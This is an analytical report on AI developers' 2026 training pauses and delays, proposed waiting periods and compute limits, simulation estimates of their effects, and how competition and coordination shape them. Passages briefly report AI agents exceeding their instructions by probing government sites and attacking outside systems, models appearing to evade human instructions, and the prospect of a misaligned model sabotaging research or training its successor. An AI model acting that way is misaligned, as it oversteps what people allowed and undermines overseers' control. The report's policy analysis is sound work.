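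OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its monitoring. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tool use by models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Outsiders could not check whether these changes were the real reason for the pause. Yicai reported that some people online suspected a safety pause could be used to hide a training run that was going badly.

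Sam Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, and that the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out 16 days after the announcement. Models close to release have finished most of their training, so a pause mainly affects models due months later. By then it's hard to tell how much of any delay the pause caused.

OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites. This time it stopped training its latest models and set no date for resuming. According to KQED, the company said it would restart only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

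The length of the second pause is unknown, but OpenAI had probably resumed some training by early November. On 6 November, 42 days after the pause began, it gave SecureBio updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that refused requests an earlier version had accepted. This change probably required further training. The largest runs may have restarted on a different date.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the companies' temporary slowdowns a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Both of OpenAI's pauses fell short of this because the company itself decided when to stop, which work to exempt and when it was safe to continue.

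### What Anthropic delayed

Several news reports on 30 November said that Anthropic had delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks. Johnson was among them. But Amodei's essay, on which these reports relied, applies the six weeks to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes it correctly as a training delay. The essay announced four measures, which affect different stages of a model's development:

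- **Pretraining:** Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- **Internal deployment:** It limited its staff's use of one frontier model, but gave neither the model's name nor the length of the delay.
- **General release:** It held back new frontier models because of its misuse classifiers, the pause that Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, covers.
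- **Research use:** As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to improve later ones.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph on pretraining from Amodei's essay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic could extend it if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

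The model from this run will probably reach customers at least six weeks late too, unless Anthropic recovers some of the time by using the extra weeks to prepare better training data.

Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much Anthropic was giving up. Archimedes asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on post-training anyway, in which case the delay might have slowed it little. Jacob Young thought faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee would expose it. RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. This could slow the company for longer than the late start, since those researchers may not return to capability work in January.

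Amodei thinks companies should slow down enough to manage the risks, but he writes that pausing AI development altogether is "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology has great benefits.

### Waiting periods for research use

A waiting period is a fixed time during which researchers are not allowed to use a new model to help improve later models. They can keep working with older models. The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones.

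Amodei wants a federal law to set the waiting period at 60 to 90 days at first and to let a qualified agency lengthen it considerably. The rule would cover frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". He intends the waiting period to separate uses of AI that companies have relied on for years, such as writing code to filter training data, from a future in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.

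In August, the AI Futures Project proposed a stricter version in which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could assist AI research. At OpenAI's recent pace of a leading model every two or three months, OpenAI's researchers would be using models about three to four generations behind the latest. Under Amodei's proposal they would be roughly one generation behind, and under Anthropic's trial they would use the previous model for only two extra weeks.

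| Waiting period | Models that researchers could use, at one new model every two to three months |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's trial) | The newest model, after two weeks |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposed law) | Usually the previous model |
| 9 months (AI Futures Project) | A model about three to four generations old |

A waiting period limits how soon a company's researchers may use a new model to build the next one, but it doesn't require the company to delay public release. The AI Futures Project notes that a long waiting period could even reverse the usual order, with the public getting a model before researchers may use it for that work. Society would then have more time to adapt to each model before it sped up research. The wait would also postpone when a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

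The rule would be hard to enforce because an auditor would have to examine what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group would ideally allow new models to be used for testing, monitoring and safety research, but a company could exploit such exceptions by labelling capability work as safety work. The group suggests dropping the exceptions if they make the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

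### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The group's estimates come from a simulation called the AI Futures Model, which treats AI research as a process that feeds back on itself. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Computing power and coding work, by people or AI, determine how many useful experiments a company can run.
2. The model combines this with "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run. Together they determine how fast the company improves its algorithms, and further improvements become harder to find over time.
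3. Better algorithms and more computing power for training make the next AI systems more capable.
4. Those systems can do more of the coding and make better research decisions, so they speed up the first two steps.

The simulation repeats this loop until AI reaches a chosen level of capability, and the forecast is the date when that happens. To estimate a rule's effect, the researchers change the relevant input and compare the new date with the old one. A waiting period temporarily replaces the newest system in step 4 with an older one, and a compute limit reduces the computing power available in step 1.

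Two of the model's milestones matter for the estimates below. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays:

| Measure | Capability | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
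| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-to-90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

Half of the simulated delays are longer than the median and half are shorter. Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining run is slightly too low.

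### Why a repeated wait matters more than one pause

Anthropic's six-week postponement lasts three times as long as its waiting period, but its estimated effect is much smaller. It delays dangerous capabilities by only about 5% to 7% of its own length:

2 ÷ 42 ≈ 5%

3 ÷ 42 ≈ 7%

If postponing a pretraining run delays a model's release by six weeks, it sets the company's research back by far less than six weeks, mainly because research continues in the meantime. Staff can keep improving algorithms and data with the models they already have, and the company can use the computers reserved for the run for other work. When the run begins, it can use what researchers learned during the delay.

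A waiting period also lets research continue, but at the slower speed that the older model allows. The resulting delay depends on how much the newer model would have helped. If a wait lasts *w* days and the new model makes research *m* times as fast as the old one did, the time lost on each new model is roughly

*w* × (1 − 1/*m*).

Suppose a new model makes research 25% faster. A 14-day wait then costs

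14 × (1 − 1/1.25) = 2.8 days.

This is about the same as the estimated delay from Anthropic's postponed run, but the company loses the time again with every new model. Over six models, it would lose about 17 days. If each model doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 7 days per model, or 42 days over six. This calculation is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's, but it shows why the wait causes a longer delay as AI takes over more of the research. A single pause in 2026 comes before most of that acceleration.

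The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude remain once recursive self-improvement takes off, an assumption he calls optimistic. The waits would then total 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because research would continue during each wait. Häggström had earlier compared AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown from 90 km/h to 50. He thinks the driver should stop, and now considers 85 km/h a fairer description of Amodei's proposal.

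Lifland is more positive about the trial. He calls its effect "non-negligible" and thinks it would give companies practice following such a rule. He supports the 60-to-90-day version as a first step but wants a longer wait. The estimates suggest a longer wait would help roughly in proportion to its length. The proposed law's wait is about four to six times as long as Anthropic's, and its modelled delays are about four to five times as long.

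### Limits on computing power for research

AI companies use the same kinds of chips to serve customers, run experiments and train new models. A compute limit would cap the share of this computing power that goes to research on making models more capable. Companies could use the rest to serve customers, so they would keep earning money from existing models while progress on new ones slowed.

The AI Futures Project proposed that companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research. This would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, including all training, experiments and AI agents used for that purpose.

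Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because much research contributes to both. The group would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that secretly used this share to improve its models would have to reveal the improvements to its competitors. Publishing could also make the safety work less useful, because companies might keep their best production code out of the experiments to avoid revealing it. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it once the publication rules work.

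Companies could also evade the customer share. An outside firm could pay to use a model, generate training data with it and send the data back to the developer. To prevent this, developers would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

The strictest compute limit would reserve all computing power for customers, which amounts to a pause in training. Even then, people could find ways to run existing models more efficiently. Companies might also stockpile training data before the pause to catch up quickly afterwards.

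The AI Futures Project simulated the 70% and 25% minimums from the point at which AI fully automates software engineering. It assumed that safety research would advance capability as much as an extra 5% of computing power would, so the effective total for capability research was 10%. In these simulations, most of the extra time from a constant limit came at relatively low levels of capability. The nine-month waiting period allowed faster progress at first and slowed it more at higher levels.

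The effect of a compute limit depends on how much compute a company was using before. Suppose it had used half of its computing power for capability research. A cut to an effective 10% would leave a fifth as much for that research. Research might slow by less than a factor of five, because staff could choose their experiments more carefully. If its speed only halved, a year's progress would take two years, a delay of 12 months. This hypothetical delay is longer than any of the median estimates for waiting periods, but only if the limit stayed in force for the full two years.

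The AI Futures Project would prefer to gain more of the extra time later, when systems are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. Extra time at lower capability levels could still let a company with weak security improve it before it has a more powerful model for someone to steal.

Johnson reports that Amodei is open to compute limits but more enthusiastic about blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities before their safeguards are ready. Companies would have a reason to invest in safety because they could avoid a delay by making their models safer, whereas a compute limit would slow careful and careless companies equally.

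Lifland disagrees because he thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak for such decisions. In August, the AI Futures Project had itself described this kind of rule as potentially the best one and gave the example of limiting each company to 1% existential risk per month, but nobody can yet measure such a risk reliably. Companies would press the assessors for favourable results, and a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. An auditor can check a 70% minimum with far less room for argument. Lifland still supports giving governments the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

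### How reliable the estimates are

The figures for the 60-to-90-day wait assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models, and Anthropic's trial covers only those that advance the frontier. If a company could make many small updates and use each one immediately, its researchers would get much of the benefit of a new model before any waiting period began, and the real delay would be shorter than estimated.

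The simulation also assumes that better AI greatly speeds up AI research. If physical limits or scarce computing power slow research more than the simulation assumes, a new system will help less and waiting to use it will delay progress less. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this, and argues that people who doubt rapid self-improvement should find the rule easier to accept because they would expect it to change little. A waiting period would therefore have the largest effect if AI rapidly improved itself, which is what most worries the rule's supporters.

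Lifland describes the medians as highly uncertain midpoints of wide distributions. Members of the group also disagree about the dates, and their median forecasts for the full automation of software engineering range from 2027 to 2030. The estimated delay from a rule may be somewhat more reliable than any forecast date, because the researchers compare two simulations with the same assumptions. But it still depends on how quickly research accelerates, which is one of the main things the group disagrees about.

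The same group published an earlier timeline model with *AI 2027*. In 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal criticized it in detail, arguing that its accelerating growth curves had little theoretical or empirical support. The group has since rebuilt its model, but no company has yet automated AI research, so nobody can test its predictions about what would happen next.

The group also wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, and a finding that voluntary delays achieve little supports that position. The comparison between the measures is more convincing than the exact number of days, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using their best models while a pretraining run waits, whereas a waiting period keeps them from using each new model for capability research.

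## How competition limits the effect of one company's delay

When one company holds back a model, customers have to wait only until a competitor offers one as good. So a delay by the leading developer can't hold back the field for longer than its lead, unless its competitors lose time too. In late 2026 the leading American companies were weeks apart on public tests, and the best Chinese model was about two months behind when it came out. Competitors probably lose some time because they learn from the leader's models, but there is little evidence that they have copied one another's delays.

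### How much of a delay reaches the public

Suppose the leading developer plans to release a model with a new ability, and its nearest competitor will release an equally capable model *g* months later. The leader then delays by *d* months. Customers get the ability as soon as either company offers it, so the best available model arrives later by

min(*d*, *g*),

the smaller of the two numbers. Take a lead of three months as an illustration. A six-week delay passes through in full, because the leader still releases first. A five-month delay holds back the best available model by only three months, because the competitor releases its model two months before the leader does.

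The effect of one company's delay depends only on its nearest competitor. A company that isn't in the lead can delay its model for a year without changing when the best available model comes out.

The competitor may also fall behind its own schedule. Developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and they copy one another's methods. If the competitor loses a share *s* of the leader's delay, it releases its model *g* + *sd* months after the leader's original date, and the best available model arrives later by

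min(*d*, *g* + *sd*).

The table uses the same illustrative three-month lead (*g* = 3). With *s* = 0.3, any delay up to *g* ÷ (1 − *s*), or about 4.3 months, passes through in full. The five-month delay is longer than that, so only 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.5 months of it passes through.

| Leader's delay | Competitor loses no time | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
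| 5 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 6.6 months | 10.2 months |

The value of *s* depends on what the leader delays. If it delays general release, competitors can't train on the model's answers. If it postpones a training run, competitors notice nothing until the model fails to appear months later. If it withholds a finished model but lets its own researchers use it, its lead may grow during the delay. In that last case, the calculation describes only when the public gets the ability, because the ability already exists inside the company.

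### How far apart the developers are

In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) of Epoch AI compared the leading American companies in *The Epoch Brief*, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 169, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 166. Google released Argon to the public on 13 October, 42 days after Fable 5.1 came out. Google's own safety restriction accounts for up to 13 of those days, because only a limited group had access to Argon from 30 September until the public release.

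The lead changes hands often. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had set a record score of 174 on one index by 11 November. Fable 5.2 still led every public model on a different index on 3 December, after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so Anthropic's lead had lasted at least 22 days.

That second index comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses it to measure the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model's lag is counted from the first day a public closed model reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in those 29 days. The right value for *g*, the time a competitor takes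 to match a particular model, is the 64-day lag at release.

Other ways of measuring give longer or shorter gaps. Scores rise in jumps and two models rarely have the same score, so an analyst has to compare a trailing model with the next leading model above or below it, or fit smooth curves to both groups. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers the curves because the other two methods overestimate or underestimate the time. Some published gaps are differences in score rather than time. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, but converting that into months requires knowing how quickly scores were rising.

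| Who trails whom | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google behind Anthropic, October 2026 | 42 days | Dates and scores from Mantell and Stewart and Raschka |
| OpenAI behind Anthropic, December 2026 | At least 22 days | Dates from Bogaart and colleagues and Raschka |
| Best Chinese open-weight model, November 2026 | 64 days at release | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo), December 2026 | 175 days at release | Raschka |
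| Open-weight models behind closed ones, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| Chinese models behind American ones, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

Amodei gave similar but less precise figures in a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces. He wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and he called Anthropic's six-week postponement "very substantial" in such a race. If the postponement makes a model six weeks late, it delays the best public model by six weeks when Anthropic is six weeks ahead, and by about half as long when Anthropic is only 22 days ahead.

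All the measured gaps are between public models, and as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The real leads could be longer or shorter than the public ones, depending on which company waits longer to release its models.

### Two models that competitors partly replaced

The first Claude Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April, scored 165 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 162, on 23 April. By October the Chinese company Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that scored 160. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores are based on only a few tests. But Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in an Epoch experiment, for about $1,000 each.

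So the public got most of Mythos's measured hacking ability within weeks. Anthropic's restriction may still have prevented some misuse, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had safeguards, which the index doesn't measure. Safeguards are much easier to remove from a model that anyone can download, such as GLM-5.3, so its release probably reduced the value of holding Mythos back more than GPT-5.5's did.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra also had less effect on the field than on OpenAI. OpenAI's customers waited 17 to 47 days for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was out by 11 November. If Fable 5.2 was at least as good as the cancelled model, customers willing to switch waited at most 11 to 41 days. If GPT-6.1 Astra would not have been the best model available in October, the cancellation didn't delay the best available model.

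### What competitors lose when the leader slows down

The AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at about four to eight months in August, but estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Its reason is that much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The two estimates together imply a value for *s*. If a competitor needs *D* months to close a gap of *g* months while the leader stands still, then *D* = *g* + *sD*, so

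*s* = 1 − *g*/*D*.

With *D* = 12, *s* is 0.33 for a gap of eight months and 0.67 for a gap of four months. On these estimates, Chinese developers would be delayed by between a third and two thirds of any American delay. This range is rough, because both estimates behind it are rough, and it applies only if all the American leaders slow down. If only Anthropic slowed down, Chinese companies could distil OpenAI's models.

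The gap in computing power is one reason to believe that followers depend on the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Companies with so much less hardware would struggle to stay within months of the frontier if they had to repeat all the research themselves. *America First* similarly argues, in discussing open models, that slowing American capabilities would probably slow progress elsewhere too. That argument relies on a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech of what explains the Chinese companies' results, and its author doesn't know how confident Leech is in the estimate.

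RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models significantly harder to distill and that Chinese companies are falling behind as a result. Raschka's figures don't support this so far, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release and its successor was 64 days behind.

A leading company that delays a release for safety might be able to regain the lead it loses. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American advantage lies more in having about nine times as much computing power as China than in a research lead of a few months. Epoch's data on chip imports give a ratio of about seven to one. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It would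 then gain 0.9 months of lead every month and recover from a six-week delay in about seven weeks. But American leads haven't been growing nearly that fast, perhaps because distillation lets Chinese companies make up much of the difference.

### A race in which safety costs the leader its place

The pass-through calculation takes the companies' schedules as given, whereas in practice each company sets its schedule partly by watching the others. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. It works as follows:

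1. Each team has a capability, which chance determines.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety.
3. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the winner's safety level.
4. In a disaster every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a competitor's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

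Consider two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s₁*, the other team can win only by choosing a level below *s₁* − Δ. Its expected payoff from winning is then at most *s₁* − Δ, while its expected payoff from losing is (1 − *e*)*s₁*. It has no reason to cut its own safety to win as long as

*s₁* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s₁*, or *s₁* ≤ Δ/*e*.

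The leader wants to avoid a disaster but also wants to win, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, or full safety if its lead is large enough. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 cuts that chance to 20%. If the lead were 0.2 and enmity were 1, the chance would be 80%.

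Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that enmity between teams increases the danger, and that adding teams can too, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team may take more safety precautions when it doesn't know how close its competitor is than when it knows the competitor is right behind.

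These results depend on the assumption that one team wins everything. A company that releases a model three weeks after its competitor normally keeps its customers and tries again with the next model, so it can be more cautious than a team in this race. The assumption would be more realistic if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a short lead became permanent. The race model also assumes that safety always reduces speed, although Parrack points out that accidents do too: failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

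Anthropic's current safety policy follows the same logic by making delay depend partly on a significant lead.

### A race to release first

*Racing to the Precipice* has no release dates, an omission that Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, tries to correct. Two identical companies start developing a model at the same time, and each chooses when to release it. The model becomes more valuable and less harmful the longer the company works on it, but each extra month adds less. The company that releases first gets the larger share of the market. A company that releases at time *t* earns

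(market share) × (value of the model at *t*) × e^(−*rt*),

where the last term reduces the value of later income.

A company with no competitor would wait until further improvement was no longer worth the lost time. In Qi's numerical example, which has no particular unit of time, this happens at 2.40, when the model has reached 91% of its maximum quality. With a competitor, the first company to release gets 70% of the market and the other gets 30%. If both plan to release at 2.40 and split the market equally, either can raise its share from 50% to 70% by releasing slightly earlier. The other then has the same reason to release even earlier. The companies stop moving their dates forward only when being first with a poor model is worth no more than being second with a good one. In the example, that happens at 0.38, when the model has reached 32% of its maximum quality. The best date for society,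 counting the harm that an unfinished model does, is 2.64.

Qi concludes that both companies release at 0.38, but the payoffs in Qi's model contradict this. Half the market at 0.38 is worth about 0.15, while 30% of the market at 2.40 is worth about 0.21, so one company would do better to wait. A more consistent result is that one company rushes and the other follows much later with a better AI model. The public would still get the first AI model too early, but Qi's model would no longer predict that companies release together, as Qi says they did in November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all launched AI models in less than two weeks. Companies that each release something every few months will sometimes launch together by chance.

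The main result depends on the advantage of releasing first. As the two companies' market shares approach 50%, they wait almost as long as a company with no competitor would. A 70% share for releasing one day earlier seems too high for AI in 2026, when the best model changes every few weeks and many customers can switch. Qi also assumes that longer development always makes a model safer. That assumption fits a model with weak safeguards, but OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra partly because further development had made it more dangerous.

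Qi argues that a compulsory wait before release makes models worse if companies must freeze them when the wait begins, because companies then finish sooner to keep their place in the race. In Qi's example, a wait of 0.19 leaves the release date at 0.38 but cuts quality from 32% to 17%. Qi accepts that this result disappears if companies can keep improving their models during the wait, and offers China's approval system as a real example of freezing. But Chinese developers adjust their models during the review, and OpenAI repaired GPT-6.2 Astra while SecureBio was testing it.

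Promises can solve the problem in Qi's model if competitors can detect and punish broken promises. Both companies then wait until as late as 2.40. If nobody can enforce the promises, the companies ignore them. Qi quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who said that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors carried on. Kaplan said this when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

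### Whether competitors copy a delay

Amodei calls the spread of responsible practices from one company to its competitors a "race to the top". If delays spread the same way, competitors would slow down as much as the leader did. In the pass-through calculation, *s* would rise to 1 and even a long delay would pass through in full.

The events of August to November 2026 are the best available test, because the three leading companies all held something back:

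- **August:** OpenAI restricted its work on GPT-6 Astra and announced that it had paused some training.
- **September:** Amodei called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed similar calls. OpenAI paused training again on the 25th, and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public on the 28th.
- **30 September:** Google limited access to Gemini 4 Argon. It released the model to the public 13 days later.
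- **30 November:** Anthropic announced its six-week postponement and its other delays.

OpenAI acted first and Anthropic announced its training delay last, so if any company followed another's example, it may have been Anthropic. But OpenAI had its own reasons to act. Its agents had attacked outside systems, and Parrack reports that it eventually notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity. Google's restriction came two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, which is very little time to see a competitor's decision, test a model and reach a similar decision, but enough to change how a company announces one.

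The companies were also reacting to the same events. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down, the attack on Hugging Face and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reported that pressure to slow down had grown after models appeared to evade human instructions. Political pressure grew at the same time. President Trump's meeting with AI executives and the White House accord both came at the end of September.

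Anthropic's postponement is the closest example of one company copying another's delay, because no incident at Anthropic prompted it. It came two months after OpenAI's second pause, long enough to have been a response. But Anthropic has not said that it was matching OpenAI, and it could afford to wait more easily than before because it had raised $81 billion on the stock market 11 days before the announcement. OpenAI then echoed Amodei's call for guardrails (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), but endorsing rules for every company is a much smaller commitment than delaying a model.

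OpenAI's response to Mythos in April is evidence against the idea that one company's delay leads others to delay. Anthropic's decision to withhold the model was public and drew wide attention, and OpenAI had no comparable incident of its own that would make its response harder to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone that month. It did restrict GPT-5.5 Cyber to selected organisations, so it may have copied the limits on hacking tools but not the delay.

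Amodei acknowledges in his November essay that a company following the strategy gains influence over others by leading, but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. If competition from Anthropic made the best model arrive eight weeks earlier, and every competitor then copied a six-week delay, the model would still arrive two weeks earlier than it otherwise would have. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic speeds up the field, so the real net effect could be better or worse than in this example.

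When Anthropic agreed in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, Amodei asked governments to require the same of its competitors. He also wrote that without government support, companies would find some ways of coordinating a slower pace legally difficult.

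## Getting every developer to delay together

If all the leading developers delayed together, none could cut the delay short by releasing first. They have never delayed together. In 2023 the signatories of an open letter asked for a six-month pause, but no leading developer announced one. In September 2026 the leaders of four companies publicly supported a slower pace, but they did not settle what to delay or for how long. An agreement between the companies to delay could break US antitrust law, and it would not cover Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project expects American action alone to gain about a year at most, and an international agreement to gain years or even decades.

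### The six-month pause of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. It eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

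The pause the letter called for would have lasted until late September. In May, Google said it was training Gemini. When it announced the finished model in December, it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. In July, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2 the same month, but neither model was clearly more powerful than GPT-4, so the letter may not have applied to them.

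OpenAI came closest to doing what the letter asked. Sam Altman said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. But he was correcting a claim in an early version of the letter, and he didn't say that OpenAI had changed its plans. If its plans hadn't changed, the letter didn't delay OpenAI.

The letter would have been hard to comply with in any case. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the computing power it took to train, so a competitor couldn't be sure whether its next model would exceed the limit. The letter also didn't explain how anyone would verify the pause.

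### The calls of September 2026 and the White House accord

In 2026 the calls came from the companies themselves. Employees of several developers had asked in July for the means to slow down later. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Amodei later summarised its plan in three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees.
2. Democratic governments and the industry govern the pace of AI together.
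3. The United States seeks coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic carried out the first step alone. The other two steps need government involvement. The summary gives no start date or length for a slowdown.

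President Trump rejected the idea the next day. He accepted that the government could add "guardrails" but said he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). After hosting Chinese president Xi Jinping later that month, Trump said the US would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). His administration had kept the public from using two leading models in June, so it was willing to delay particular models while opposing a general slowdown.

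On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that includes a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord says that companies should set up four layers of control:

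- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

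The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. None of the four layers sets a waiting time or requires a company to hold back a model. A developer could satisfy all of them and launch on its planned date unless an auditor found a fault that took time to repair.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements, saying only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

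Several companies did slow some of their work that autumn, but each chose its own measure and its own dates.

### Agreeing on when a delay starts

Developers could start a joint delay on a fixed date, when models reach a certain level of capability, or after a serious incident. A fixed date is the simplest, but it delays some companies longer than others. Suppose three companies plan to release similar models on 1 March, 1 April and 1 June, and all agree to release nothing before 1 May. The first waits 61 days, the second 30 and the third none, so the first has the most reason to refuse.

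Companies would find a delay easier to accept if it were the same length for everyone. If each company released its model 30 days later than planned, the models would still come out in the same order and at the same intervals. But each company would have to tell the others its planned launch date, and it could shorten its delay by giving a date earlier than the real one.

Starting the delay only when models reach a set capability would avoid delaying harmless ones. The AI Futures Project is confident that developers should slow down sharply by the time they have an "Automated Coder". By its definition, a company has one when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. In August, some of the project's members thought an immediate slowdown would clearly be good, while others expected it to make little difference.

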